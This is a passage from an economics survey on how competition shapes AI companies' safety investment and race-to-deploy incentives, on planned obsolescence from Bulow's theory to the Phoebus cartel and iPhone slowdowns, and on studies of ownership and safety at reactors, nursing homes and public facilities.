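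Competition between the agencies makes them safer. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more and take customers from the others. Those customers are a gain for the agency but not for the industry as a whole. In Tsoy's model, an agency therefore benefits more from lower costs than the industry does, by a factor of (2 + γ(m − 2))/(2 − γ), where m is the number of agencies and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar their services are. If γ is 0.5, the factor is 1.33 for two agencies, 2.33 for five and 4 for ten. When the agencies do the final safety training themselves, and doubling the training data halves the number of accidents, they use more data than would maximise the industry's profit: 15 percent more with two agencies, 53 percent more with five and 100 percent more with ten.

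"Over-investment" here only means more investment than the industry's owners would like. If consumers' benefit from lower prices and greater supply also counts, the agencies overspend only when there are many of them or their services are very similar. With five agencies, γ has to exceed about 0.59. Even that measure leaves out the direct harm accidents do to consumers. Competition can also discourage investment by shrinking each agency's profits.

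The provider has a weaker incentive because it trains the model before bargaining over fees. It therefore bears the whole cost of extra safety but receives only part of the gain. The prison owner in the model by Hart and colleagues neglects improvements for the same reason. Suppose that the provider gets half of the gain from each deal under a subscription, that its customers still do some safety training of their own, and that quadrupling the provider's data only doubles its usefulness to them. The provider then collects about a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry. The customers would gain by jointly paying it to do more, but each negotiates alone.

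Tsoy deliberately excluded catastrophic risks and considered only everyday failures such as toxic language or unqualified advice. The results therefore don't contradict those of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. A company can win customers with a more reliable chatbot, but if it reduces the risk of a worldwide disaster, it protects its rivals as much as itself.

### Whether only profit-maximisers survive

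A broader argument is that market pressure prevents careful companies from staying at the frontier. The best models need so much computing power that only large technology companies and investors can pay for them. These backers want a return, so they are unlikely to spend billions on a company that might shelve a finished model for reasons beyond legal risk. If a company did shelve one, they could take their money and computers to a less scrupulous rival. Only companies that maximise profit would then remain at the frontier, whatever their founders intended. On this view, a mission statement or a board of trustees restrains a company only until the restraint becomes expensive, so outside regulation is the only real safeguard.

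In this argument, private investors weed out careful companies, so ownership matters more than in any of the race models. But investors can do this only to companies that need their money. Anthropic, with its founders in control and plenty of cash, could survive a short delay that annoyed its shareholders, but its computing commitments would make a long delay much harder to survive. Selection against careful companies is therefore probably weak over a few months and much stronger over several years. A state laboratory would not face this pressure from investors, but politicians might cut its budget if it fell behind.

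Even if only profit-maximisers survive, they do not necessarily have to race. People who think racing is unavoidable often describe AI development as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. The 80 percent row of the launch table is an example. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this picture, arguing that racing sacrifices safety, may bring smaller benefits than its supporters think, and makes opponents more likely to race too.

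*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, quantifies the objection. Suppose that pausing is worth 0, winning is worth W, doom is worth −D, and whoever builds the system causes doom with probability p. If the other side pauses, building alone is worth (1 − p)W − pD, so pausing too is better when p is greater than W/(W + D). That threshold is 50 percent if doom is as bad as winning is good, 10 percent if doom is nine times as bad, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. The harm from losing the race doesn't affect the threshold, because nobody can lose to a rival that has stopped.

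Above the threshold, the game becomes a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only together and will settle for a rabbit if they don't trust each other. Each side wants to pause if the other pauses and race if the other races, as in the 70 percent row of the launch table. An agreement could then hold without punishments if each side could check what the other was doing.

How much risk decision-makers will accept largely depends on how they value the outcomes. One reader of the essay pointed out that building superintelligence quickly could let people live almost forever instead of dying of old age, which might make winning seem worth a considerable risk. The essay also assumes that only the first superintelligent system matters. If a losing competitor's system could cause doom as well, the case for pausing would be stronger.

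### Restraint once the race is under way

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models a company deciding whether to deploy AGI now or let its rival do so first. Since a disaster would ruin both companies whoever caused it, the loss is the same either way and doesn't affect the choice. The decision then depends on the prize, almost all of which goes to the winner. Companies therefore deploy even when they expect to lose by it, and a worse disaster widens the range of conditions in which they do so. Tan proposes a penalty that falls only on the company that deploys an unsafe system, or making the winner share the prize.

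Tan and the essay disagree less than they seem to, because in the stag hunt racing is also the best response to a rival that is certain to race. Tan treats the rival's acceleration as given because the race has already begun, while the essay discusses whether both sides could be persuaded to stop. The case for restraint depends mainly on whether one company's restraint would change what the other does. If it wouldn't, a careful company gives up the rewards of winning and prevents little of the danger.

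Competition's effect on safety depends partly on how quickly companies can see that a rival has stopped. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled two firms that earn more as their technology advances but also raise the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, both stop before the technology passes a fixed limit, although they may go further than a monopolist would. If they find out slowly enough, they may race forever, which makes disaster certain. Neither wants to stop first, because a rival that doesn't yet know will carry on. The same thing happens if each firm suspects too strongly that the other will never stop.

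When asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind replied, "I think so." Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Their answers fit a stag hunt better than a prisoner's dilemma, though an executive risks little by favouring a pause that nobody is about to arrange.

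A second paper, Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), models firms that can pause and restart while safety research catches up. Suppose that each firm's profits grow by 10 percent a year when both race at full speed, and that safety research moves half as fast. Keeping pace with safety research lowers their profit growth by 5 percentage points, so both firms prefer it to a permanent race once racing carries an effective disaster risk of more than 5 percent a year. They may still race even when both would prefer to keep pace with safety research. At low risk only racing is an equilibrium, at intermediate risk both racing and pacing are, and at high risk only pacing is. These firms care only about profit, so a profit motive can produce restraint if the danger to profits is large enough.

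Hidden progress makes this harder, because a company that can use a model internally for months before anyone else learns of it can build a large lead before its rivals respond. Fudenberg and Koh therefore favour openness about internal capabilities, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found that information increased the danger. The findings probably differ because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose their level of safety only once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to a rival's move, which discourages a firm from speeding up when its rivals can see it.

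*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much difference a common speed limit would make. It models the period in which AI goes from automating the work of machine-learning engineers to surpassing human scientists in every field. In the model, three competing laboratories get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the risk would be 4.1 percent. Requiring every laboratory to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, without limiting its speed, would reduce the risk only to 53.6 percent. A laboratory that slowed down alone would achieve much less than a common rule, because its rivals would slow only part of the way.

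Gan also separated two reasons that laboratories rush. Each wants the commercial prize, and each ignores the losses its speed might cause the others. Removing the prize first closes more than 90 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. Averaged over both orders of removal, the prize accounts for 65 percent of the gap, or 44 percent if the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75 percent. The prize is valuable because a private owner can claim the profits, so public ownership might remove much of the pressure to rush, but not if the public owners were rival states. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

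Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they are inputs to the calculation and not its results. Gan also assumed that racing laboratories put half of their computing power into making models more capable, and then adjusted how strong the competition was until the laboratories chose to do so. The calculation shows how much a common rule would help if the scenario were right, but it is not evidence for the scenario.

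The other models use even less industry data. None estimates from data how much a company gains by being first, how much speed it loses by being careful, how likely a disaster is, or how far rivals slow down when one company does. The gain from being first is especially uncertain. Choi and colleagues expect early users' data and the cost of switching to keep customers with the first mover, but they note that the data advantage may be weaker where rivals can get similar data or where extra data soon stops helping. In the launch table above, cutting the first mover's share from 80 to 60 percent was enough to make companies test patiently instead of racing to the bottom. None of the models measures how a public laboratory behaves, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that theirs is cautious.

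## Planned obsolescence: when firms gain from products that do not last

Planned obsolescence means deliberately shortening a product's useful life so that customers buy again. The person harmed is usually the customer who paid for the product, rather than a bystander. Customers who know that a washing machine will last five years instead of ten should pay less for it, which can cancel the company's gain from selling replacements. From the early 1970s, economists worked out when a company still gains, which depends heavily on whether it sells or rents its products and on how many rivals it has.

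### A seller that competes with its own past sales

When only one company makes a product that never wears out, it can sell first to the customers who will pay most, then earn more by cutting the price and selling to others. But customers can foresee the cut, and many will wait for it. Coase (1972) argued in *Durability and Monopoly* that in the extreme case the company loses all its market power. If everyone expects the price to fall quickly to the cost of production, nobody pays more than that even at the start. Waldman (2004) explains in *Antitrust Perspectives for Durable-Goods Markets*, a survey of this research, that leasing solves the problem. A company that leases still owns every unit, so it bears the loss in their value if it later floods the market.

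In papers from 1970 onwards, the economist Peter Swan argued that a monopolist would nevertheless make its products as durable as they should be. Suppose a light bulb lasting 1,000 hours costs $1 to make and one lasting 2,000 hours costs $1.20. Customers want hours of light, so they will pay twice as much for the second bulb. A monopolist may sell too few hours of light in order to keep the price high, but it still profits most by producing those hours as cheaply as it can, which means making the longer-lasting bulb.

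Bulow (1986), in *An Economic Theory of Planned Obsolescence*, showed that Swan's argument depends on the monopolist committing to all its future sales at the start. A real company can change its plans, and after the first sales it has no reason to protect the value of the units its customers own. Customers expect this and pay less. Short-lived products reduce the problem because they leave fewer old units in customers' hands.

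### A two-period example

Suppose a monopolist operates for two periods, with no production costs and no interest. When q units are in use, the rental value of each is 100 − q per period. If the monopolist rents out its units, it earns the most by renting 50 of them at 50 each, which brings in 2,500 per period, or 5,000 in total.

Now suppose the company sells units that last for both periods. If it sells q₁ units in the first period, it maximizes its second-period profit by selling another (100 − q₁)/2 units at a price of (100 − q₁)/2 each. A first-period buyer gets one period's use, worth 100 − q₁, and a unit that can be resold for (100 − q₁)/2. The company can therefore charge 1.5(100 − q₁) in the first period, and its total profit is 1.5q₁(100 − q₁) + (100 − q₁)²/4. Profit is highest when q₁ is 40. The company then sells 40 units at 90 and 30 more at 30, which brings in 3,600 + 900 =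 4,500.

If the units last for only one period, the company sells 50 at a price of 50 in each period and again earns 5,000 in total. In the table, the customers' gain is what the product is worth to them minus what they pay.

| | Units in use, first period | Units in use, second period | Company's profit | Customers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renter | 50 | 50 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 7,500 |
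| Seller, units last both periods | 40 | 70 | 4,500 | 3,250 | 7,750 |
| Seller, units last one period | 50 | 50 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 7,500 |

Most of the missing 500 comes from the second period, when 70 units are in use. At a rental value of 30 each, they are worth 2,100, which is 400 less than 50 units would be. The other 100 comes from the first period, when the company sells only 40 units so that fewer old ones will be in use later.

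The company could earn the full 5,000 from durable units if it could commit to selling only 50, at a price of 100 each. But afterwards it could sell another 25 units for a total of 625. This would reduce the value of the 50 units customers already owned from 50 each to 25. Customers can foresee this, so they would pay only 75 each at the start.

Renting out a product removes the motive to shorten its life, because a firm that puts too many units on the market lowers the rent on all the units it owns. Most AI companies charge by subscription or by use, which resembles renting, so this particular motive is weak for them. They can still retire a model that customers rely on.

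The seller in the example gains 500 by shortening the product's life, while its customers lose 750. An owner that gave equal weight to both would make the durable version. The seller has less incentive to shorten the product's life when replacements are expensive to make. If each unit cost 10 to make regardless of how long it lasted, and the seller had to choose between the two lifespans, the short-lived version would earn 4,050 and the durable one 4,025. Above a unit cost of about 10.6, the durable version would earn more.

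Bulow gives a similar example in which the seller can choose any lifespan in between. Units cost 20 to make in the first period, however long they last, and 10 in the second. A company that rents out its units makes all of them last, but a company that sells them makes 40 and lets half wear out after one period. Customers gain 2,312.5 if the company sells and 2,025 if it rents, but selling lowers the company's profit by more than the difference. Bulow therefore warned that antitrust orders forcing companies such as IBM to sell machines as well as rent them could harm society, even if the orders reduced monopoly power.

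These results depend on the models' assumptions. *Durable-Goods Monopoly with Discrete Demand* (Bagnoli, Salant and Swierzbinski, 1989) assumes a limited number of separate buyers instead of a smooth demand curve. Under that assumption, Coase's prediction fails and renting is not always more profitable than selling. Waldman thinks later price cuts are rarely a problem in practice, because companies can often promise future prices in a contract or build a reputation for not cutting them.

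### Rivals and new versions

Competition gives a company a reason to make its products last. Customers who already own a working machine don't need a new one from a rival, so rivals produce less. In one of Bulow's examples, where every lifespan costs the same to provide, a monopolist would let all its first-period units wear out before the second period. With two companies, 60 percent of the units would last, and with five, 92 percent would.

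Bulow's theory predicts that companies that collude on durability will make shorter-lived products. Each company's durable units reduce the others' later sales, so the companies could earn more by agreeing to shorten product life.

The theory also predicts that a dominant company will sell more and rent less as rivals appear. Bulow checked this in the accounts of IBM and the copier maker Xerox. Between 1970 and 1983, sales rose from 27 to 58 percent of IBM's revenue and from 22 to 46 percent of Xerox's. Both companies faced more competition by 1983, but changes in tax law had also made leasing less attractive, so the figures only weakly support the prediction.

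A company can make a product obsolete without making it break. Bulow suspected that planned obsolescence was mainly about how often companies release new versions and whether old ones remain compatible with them. Waldman in 1993 and Jay Pil Choi in 1994 took up this idea, and both found that a monopolist may introduce new products that devalue the old ones, even when this lowers its total profit.

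The two-period example can show how a company hurts itself in this way. Suppose the seller can prepare a new edition that makes every old copy worthless, and then sell 50 new copies at 50 each in the second period. First-period buyers expect the new edition, so they pay only for one period's use, and the company earns 5,000 less the cost of the edition. If the edition costs 300, the company makes 4,700, more than the 4,500 it would make without one. If it costs 800, the company makes only 4,200 and would have done better with a binding promise never to revise. Without such a promise, it revises anyway, because once it has sold the first 50 copies, the new edition brings in 1,700 after costs, while more copies of the old one would bring in only 625.

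Such promises are harder to write into a contract than promises about prices, because nobody can specify in advance which improvements are worthwhile. Waldman therefore expects the problem to be more common with new versions and research spending than with price cuts.

Waldman also criticises Swan for assuming that customers can combine several old units to get the equivalent of a new one. That is true of light bulbs but not of cars. When customers differ in how much they care about quality, a monopolist gains from letting used cars deteriorate too fast, because the customers who care most will then pay more for a new one.

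### The light-bulb cartel

The best-known case of planned obsolescence is the Phoebus cartel, named after the Swiss company that ran it. Leading light-bulb makers, including Osram of Germany and Philips of the Netherlands, formed it in Geneva in the mid-1920s. Electronic Design's *Now It Comes to Light* (2014) summarises the research of the historian Markus Krajewski, who found that the cartel limited bulbs to 1,000 hours when many had previously lasted 1,500 to 2,000. The cartel tested its members' bulbs and fined companies whose bulbs lasted too long. A table from 1929 set out the fines in Swiss francs (Allen, 2017).

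The manufacturers' defence was that a longer-lasting bulb wastes electricity. A hotter filament gives more light per watt but burns out sooner. Suppose that doubling a bulb's life to 2,000 hours means 10 percent less light per watt, and that electricity costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Two ordinary 60-watt bulbs, used one after the other, use $18 of electricity over 2,000 hours, while a long-life bulb giving the same light uses $20. The long-life bulb then saves money only if a bulb costs more than $2.

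Official inquiries differed about the cartel's motives. According to Wikipedia's *Phoebus cartel*, a US court that ruled against General Electric under antitrust law found that profit had been a consideration in how long bulbs lasted. Britain's Monopolies and Restrictive Practices Commission was more sympathetic. It wrote in its 1951 report that ordinary bulbs had been designed to last at least 1,000 hours even before the cartel, and that no single lifespan could suit every customer. The commission was harsher on the industry in general. On the day the report came out, a minister told Parliament that companies supplying about 60 percent of Britain's lamps had restricted competition, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 13 November 1951 vol 493 cc20-3W* (1951).

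The physics makes 1,000 hours a defensible choice, but it does not explain why the cartel needed to fine companies for exceeding it. If customers preferred brighter bulbs with shorter lives, a company that made longer-lasting ones would have lost business without any fine. Fines may have been needed because customers notice when a bulb burns out but not how much electricity it wastes, so a company could have won them over with a long-lasting but inefficient bulb. A standard for light per watt would have addressed that problem more directly. The fines fit Bulow's prediction about collusion, and they would have protected the members' sales whatever the engineers believed.

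The members of the Phoebus cartel needed an agreement, inspections and fines to keep bulb lives short, because each could gain by selling longer-lasting bulbs. The case therefore does not show that a company acting alone would have shortened the life of its bulbs.

### Textbooks

A new edition of a college textbook usually makes the old one unsellable at the campus bookshop. Bulow describes a law student who asked John Kaplan, a professor at Stanford, whether the previous edition of Kaplan's textbook would be good enough for the course. Kaplan replied that no intelligent author would revise a book in a way that let students keep using the old version.

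*An Empirical Analysis of Planned Obsolescence* (Iizuka, 2007) found evidence that publishers revise textbooks more often when competition from used copies increases, as the theory predicts. But the time since the last revision also had a significant effect, so Iizuka concluded that planned obsolescence was not the only reason for frequent revisions. Publishers also revise books because they go out of date. UCLA Anderson Review reports that Gregory Mankiw, who wrote two leading economics textbooks, defended his revisions by saying that he had added behavioural economics in one edition and more on bank capital after the 2008 financial crisis.

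Textbook revisions would be most profitable if students did not expect them. Chevalier and Goolsbee (2005), in *Are Durable Goods Consumers Forward Looking*, tested whether students do, using sales of economics, psychology and biology textbooks from 1997 to 2001. New books cost about the same throughout the life of an edition, but a student who bought one just before a revision could not resell it to the bookshop. Students took this into account and were more sensitive to the price of a new book when a revision was likely. In simulations, publishers could not raise their revenue by revising more often, and might have lowered it.

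Even so, publishers would care if used books disappeared. *Secondary Markets and Firm Profits* (Schmitt and Shi, 2018) studied 53 introductory economics textbooks sold between 1997 and 2007. Publishers most often revised them after six semesters, and never waited more than eight. In the first semester that used copies were available, about 20 percent of enrolled students bought one, and the share buying new copies fell by about 10 percentage points. Roughly half of the used copies therefore seem to have replaced new ones.

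Schmitt and Shi then built a model of students' and publishers' decisions to estimate what would happen if nobody could resell a book. New books would be about 6.9 percent cheaper, because students would no longer pay for the chance to resell them. But publishers would sell more copies and spend less on revisions, so their profits would rise by 42.6 percent. Similar studies of video games and cars estimated manufacturers' gain at more than 50 percent.

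These results are compatible with those of Chevalier and Goolsbee. Publishers may already revise about as often as is profitable, so revising faster would not help them. Ending resale would, because it would remove competition from used books and much of the cost of revising. Banning the resale of electronic textbooks could do this. Students who understand what is happening can pay less for a book they cannot resell, but this has not stopped publishers from revising frequently.

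The evidence on prices is less consistent. In *Durable Goods Price Cycles*, Bond and Iizuka (2005) found that economics textbooks became more expensive as used copies spread and an edition neared its end. They suggest this happens because publishers stop trying to sell to students who would resell the book and charge more to those who want to keep it.

Textbooks are also unusual because the professor chooses the book and the student pays for it. Schmitt and Shi assume that professors largely ignore prices and revisions when they choose. If so, a publisher that revised less often would gain few extra customers, and competition would encourage durability less than it does in Bulow's model.

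### Phones that slow down after purchase

Software updates let a manufacturer change how well a product works after selling it. *From Planned to Dynamic Obsolescence*, by Arbuzov, Kerman and Tenev (2025), models a monopolist that can try to shorten the life of units it has already sold. The attempt costs money and may fail, for instance because public outcry forces the company to reverse it.

The monopolist always tries to make the units it has sold stop working, because their failure creates new customers. But buyers expect this and pay less at the start, so the company would earn more if it could commit to leaving the product alone. Arbuzov and colleagues suggest warranties and promises to buy products back, perhaps enforced by a regulator, since a company can rewrite its terms and conditions.

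In December 2017, Apple admitted that updates had slowed some older iPhones. It said that a worn battery cannot always supply the peak power the processor needs, which can make the phone shut down without warning, and that the updates prevented this by limiting the peaks. Apple apologised for not explaining this clearly and cut the price of an out-of-warranty battery replacement from $79 to $29.

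French investigators took up the case after a campaign group accused Apple of planned obsolescence, which has been a crime in France since 2015. In 2020 the consumer-protection authority fined Apple €25 million for failing to tell customers that the updates could slow their phones. It did not find that Apple had shortened the phones' lives to sell new ones. Italy's competition authority had gone further in 2018, fining Apple and Samsung over updates that impaired phones and hastened their replacement. Apple also agreed to pay up to $500 million to settle an American class action, without admitting wrongdoing.

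Researchers also disagree about why Apple released updates that slowed iPhones. According to Arbuzov and colleagues, one team of engineers concluded in 2019 that the updates were an improvised way to preserve battery life and had little to do with profit. Another study, from 2021, found that updates did no serious harm to most iPhone models. Ramesh Shankar's 2024 model predicts that a company trying to make its phones obsolete would either disable them completely or leave them alone, so Shankar attributes partial slowing to technical limits. Arbuzov and colleagues reach the opposite result by assuming that trying to shorten a product's life is costly and may fail. Each result depends on its model's assumptions, so neither model can establish what Apple intended.

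Apple's technical explanation is plausible, and a slow phone is better than one that switches itself off. The secrecy is harder to excuse, because Apple stood to gain from it. Owners who knew that the battery was to blame could replace it for $79 or less and restore the phone's speed, while those who thought the whole phone was worn out might spend several hundred dollars on a new one.

### Other reasons why products do not last

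Many products wear out quickly without any plan to make customers buy again. Marginal Revolution's *Planned obsolescence* (2007) lists changing tastes and rapid technical progress among the possible explanations, and calls both good reasons for making products that do not last. Building a phone to last twenty years makes little sense if it cannot connect to the networks in use ten years from now.

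Some customers prefer a lower price. A student who needs a desk for one year may sensibly buy a flimsy one. Conversable Economist's *The Light Bulb Cartel and Planned Obsolescence* (2014) points out that most markets offer a mixture of cheap, low-quality products and expensive, better ones, and that customers' choices strongly affect what companies make. It adds that clear cases of companies reducing quality to boost sales are hard to find.

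Firms may also make products that wear out quickly because customers cannot judge how long a product will last. Suppose a $50 toaster lasts ten years and a $30 one lasts three, but the two look identical in the shop. Few people will pay the extra $20 on the maker's word alone, so even a company that would like to make the better toaster may give up. This can happen even in a market with many competitors, and without any company wanting its toasters to break. The same problem arises with safety that customers cannot see. Bulow's theory, by contrast, deliberately assumes that customers know exactly how durable a product is.

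The best evidence that a company deliberately shortened a product's life is that it spent money to do so, or punished others for making the product last longer. The Phoebus fines are evidence of this kind, and so would be a textbook revision that only renumbers the exercises. A short life is not enough on its own, because a cheaply made toaster and one designed to fail early may both break after three years.

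Even deliberately shortening a product's life can have benefits. Arbuzov and colleagues cite work by Roland Strausz showing that customers who buy more often have more chances to punish a company for poor quality, which can lead it to make better products. But discarded products create waste, and part of the harm falls on people other than the buyer and seller. Customers who choose cheap products may therefore replace them too often, even if they know exactly how long the products last.

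### European repair and durability rules

European Union law now deals with several of these causes. Since June 2025, batteries in new smartphone and tablet models have had to keep at least 80 percent of their capacity after 800 charging cycles. Manufacturers must supply important spare parts for seven years after they stop selling a model, and any operating-system updates they issue must remain free for at least five years. A label shows how long the battery lasts on a charge and how easy the device is to repair, which helps customers judge quality before they buy.

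The EU's Right to Repair Directive, which member states had to apply from 31 July 2026, requires manufacturers to offer to repair certain products at a reasonable price even after the legal guarantee has expired. These products include washing machines, fridges, vacuum cleaners and phones. Manufacturers may not use contract terms, hardware or software to obstruct repairs unless they have a legitimate reason, such as protecting intellectual property. Customers who choose repair over replacement during the guarantee get an extra year of cover. These rights belong to consumers, so armed forces that want to repair their own weapons have to negotiate repair rights in their contracts.

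A separate directive on consumer information, which applies from 27 September 2026, bans companies from hiding that a software update will make a product work less well. The French authority punished Apple for something similar. The directive also bans companies from advertising a product they know contains a feature designed to limit its life. It doesn't ban making products that wear out quickly, so people who want a cheap desk can still buy one.

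These rules were written mainly for physical goods and do little for products that stop working when a company switches off its servers. Arbuzov and colleagues mention video games that customers had bought but could no longer play after the developer discontinued them. A European citizens' initiative, Stop Destroying Videogames, calls for publishers to leave such games playable.

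## What other industries show about ownership, financial pressure and safety

Researchers can test the theory that owners neglect harm to others against records of deaths, injuries and broken rules in other industries. The most convincing studies use a method called difference-in-differences, which compares changes over time at reactors, nursing homes or mines that changed owners with changes at similar ones that didn't. If yearly accidents fall from 10 to 6 at power plants that are sold, and from 10 to 8 at plants that aren't, the estimated effect of the sale is a fall of 2, because the sold plants would probably have improved by 2 anyway.

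### Nuclear reactors sold to independent producers

Until the late 1990s, American utilities that owned nuclear reactors charged regulated prices, which generally covered their costs and a permitted profit. When some states opened their electricity markets to competition, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies whose revenue depended on market prices. Critics feared that the new owners would spend less on safety.

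*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) used difference-in-differences to compare the reactors sold to independent companies with those that stayed under regulated prices. After the sales, the independent companies' reactors had fewer sudden power changes of the kind that signal a malfunction, fewer fires and fewer serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. Earlier research by Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram had found that the same sales raised output by 10 percentage points of capacity, or more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year. Incidents did not rise with output, even though a reactor that runs for more of the year has more chances to go wrong.

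Hausman's explanation is that a company selling at market prices loses a lot of money when its reactor is idle. Nuclear fuel is cheap, so nearly every hour of operation brings in a large profit, and a safety incident can stop the plant for weeks. For example, a 1,000-megawatt reactor with a margin of $20 per megawatt-hour earns $480,000 a day, so a 60-day shutdown would cost its owner $28.8 million. A $5 million repair that lowers the chance of such a shutdown from 30 to 10 percent would save $5.76 million on average, so a company that cares only about profit would pay for it. A utility that can pass the cost of a shutdown on to its customers has less reason to make the repair.

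This depends on a strict regulator that can close an unsafe plant, and on the owner expecting the plant to keep running. If the reactor in the example were going to close for good in a month, a shutdown could cost at most $14.4 million and the repair would save only $2.88 million, so the owner would skip it. Hausman warned that the results may not hold for plants facing closure.

The most important caveat is that catastrophes are too rare to measure, so Hausman had to assume that plants with fewer small incidents are also less likely to have a disaster. Limited liability gives an owner too little reason to prevent a disaster, as with the judgment-proof companies in Shavell's model.

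The improvement itself is also in doubt. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis of unplanned emergency shutdowns after correcting what they saw as errors in the data and method. The effect of the sales became much smaller, and it lost statistical significance when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) replied in the same journal, in *Comment*. Even on Lei and Tsai's figures, safety did not get worse, which matters more to anyone who expected the profit motive to make reactors dangerous.

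The American experience may not apply elsewhere. In *Unbundling the Atom*, Benson (2019) found large and lasting differences between countries in how reliably their reactors run. American reactors did substantially better than those in other highly developed economies, including some that had reformed their electricity markets earlier. Something besides market competition must account for part of that lead.

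Karney (2019) points out in *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation* that the reactors' sellers were regulated utilities already owned by investors. The sales therefore did not move reactors from public to private hands, so Hausman's study mainly shows what happens when private owners get a stronger profit incentive. It provides little evidence about how a government would have run the same plants.

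### Nursing homes bought by private equity

Private-equity funds buy whole companies, largely with borrowed money that the companies must repay. They usually sell the companies within three to seven years, and the fund's managers typically keep 20 percent of the profit. This gives the managers an unusually strong reason to raise a company's value quickly. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Private Equity and Healthcare* (2026) cites a study of 2022 buyouts in which the debts of private-equity-owned companies averaged 7.1 times their cash flow, more than double the ratio at listed healthcare companies.

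*Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021; final version 2024) examined how private-equity buyouts of nursing homes affect patients. The data covered about 12,400 American for-profit nursing homes between 2000 and 2017, of which private-equity funds bought 1,674 in 128 deals. They included records for 4.2 million patients on Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. The main outcome was whether a patient died during a short stay or in the 90 days after it. About one in six did.

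In a simple before-and-after comparison, the death rate rose by only 0.3 percentage points, or about 2 percent, after a purchase. But the homes also began admitting healthier patients, who were less likely to have dementia or to need help with washing and dressing. That should have lowered the death rate, so the comparison probably understates the harm.

To deal with this, Gupta and colleagues used distance as an instrument, meaning something that affects where patients go but has no other connection with their chance of dying. Most patients choose a nearby home, so they are more likely to enter a private-equity home if one is closer than the alternatives. Among the half of patients who lived relatively near a private-equity home, 24 percent went to one, compared with 4 percent of the other half. The two halves were almost identical in age, sex and health.

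Suppose the death rate in the first half is 0.4 percentage points higher, and the only relevant difference is that an extra 20 percent of its members went to private-equity homes. Those homes must then have raised the risk of death for that 20 percent by 2 percentage points. In their actual model, Gupta and colleagues also allowed for permanent differences between homes and for changes in each local market. They found an increase of about 2 percentage points, or 11 percent of the average death rate, which they estimate amounts to about 22,500 additional deaths over twelve years.

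Changes in staffing help to explain the deaths. After a purchase, the less qualified nurses and assistants who do most of the daily care worked about 3 percent fewer hours per patient, while registered nurses worked about 10 percent more. Regulators watch registered nurse staffing closely, and a home needs enough of these nurses to qualify for Medicare payments. The homes therefore cut the care that was harder to monitor, much as the theory of non-contractible quality predicts. Relative to their usual risk, healthier patients suffered more than very ill ones, perhaps because they depend less on medical treatment and more on staff having time for basic help, such as getting them to the toilet.

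Payment rules gave the nursing homes little reason to improve quality. Medicare paid a set amount per day regardless of quality, and earlier studies had found that patients hardly respond to published quality ratings. Ratings fell after purchases only at homes that relied heavily on Medicare. The homes also kept some patients longer, which increased their income because Medicare pays in full for the first 20 days.

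Debt made the decline in quality worse. Interest payments more than tripled after private equity firms bought the homes, and quality fell mainly at homes with large debts. NBER's *How Patients Fare When Private Equity Funds Acquire Nursing Homes* (2021) reports that an earlier version of the study found a 38 percent fall in the homes' cash reserves. The Carlyle Group bought the chain HCR ManorCare in 2007 for about $6.3 billion, three-quarters of it borrowed. Four years later it sold the buildings for $6.1 billion, and the chain had to rent them back. The chain could not keep up with its rent and interest and entered bankruptcy in 2018.

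The study left out non-profit homes, so the 11 percent figure compares private-equity owners with other for-profit owners. It doesn't show whether governments should run nursing homes themselves. The funds also chose which homes to buy, so the effect might be different at homes they did not buy. Some patients came to no harm, and those least inclined to enter a private-equity home may have done slightly better there.

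Other studies of private equity in nursing homes are less negative. A study of five chains in Ohio used a similar distance method and found little decline in quality, though it did not look at deaths. Another found that private-equity owners increased nursing hours where homes faced strong competition and reduced them elsewhere. Two studies found that private-equity homes did as well as others or better during the Covid-19 pandemic. The national study of deaths deserves more weight because it is larger and accounts more carefully for the change in patients, but the effect varies with local conditions.

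### Public bodies that break environmental law

*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) uses American environmental records to compare private owners with public ones, which the reactor and nursing home cases do not allow. It covers about 3,100 power plants and 1,000 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and about 4,300 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 11 percent of the power plants, 18 percent of the hospitals and 89 percent of the water utilities.

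Government-owned facilities broke the law more often, and regulators punished them less. Teodoro and Konisky (2015), in *Environmental Regulation*, a short summary for policymakers, gave these differences after allowing for factors such as size, location and local income:

| | Public facilities compared with private ones |
|---|---|
| **Power plants and hospitals** | |
| Breaking clean-air rules | 9% more likely |
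| High-priority violations | 20% more likely |
| Any punitive sanction, if in violation | 1% less likely |
| A fine, if in violation | 20% less likely |
| **Water utilities** | |
| Health violations, such as too much of a contaminant | 14% more |
| Monitoring violations, such as missed tests | 29% more likely |
| Formal enforcement, if in violation | 3% less likely |

The absolute differences are smaller than the percentages suggest, because most facilities seldom break the rules. Konisky and Teodoro estimate that public ownership adds about 0.02 health violations per water utility per year, or one every 50 years, and 0.18 monitoring violations, or one every five or six years. Monitoring violations are arguably the better measure of management, because a utility can exceed a contaminant limit when its river is dirty, but it misses a test only when someone fails to do it.

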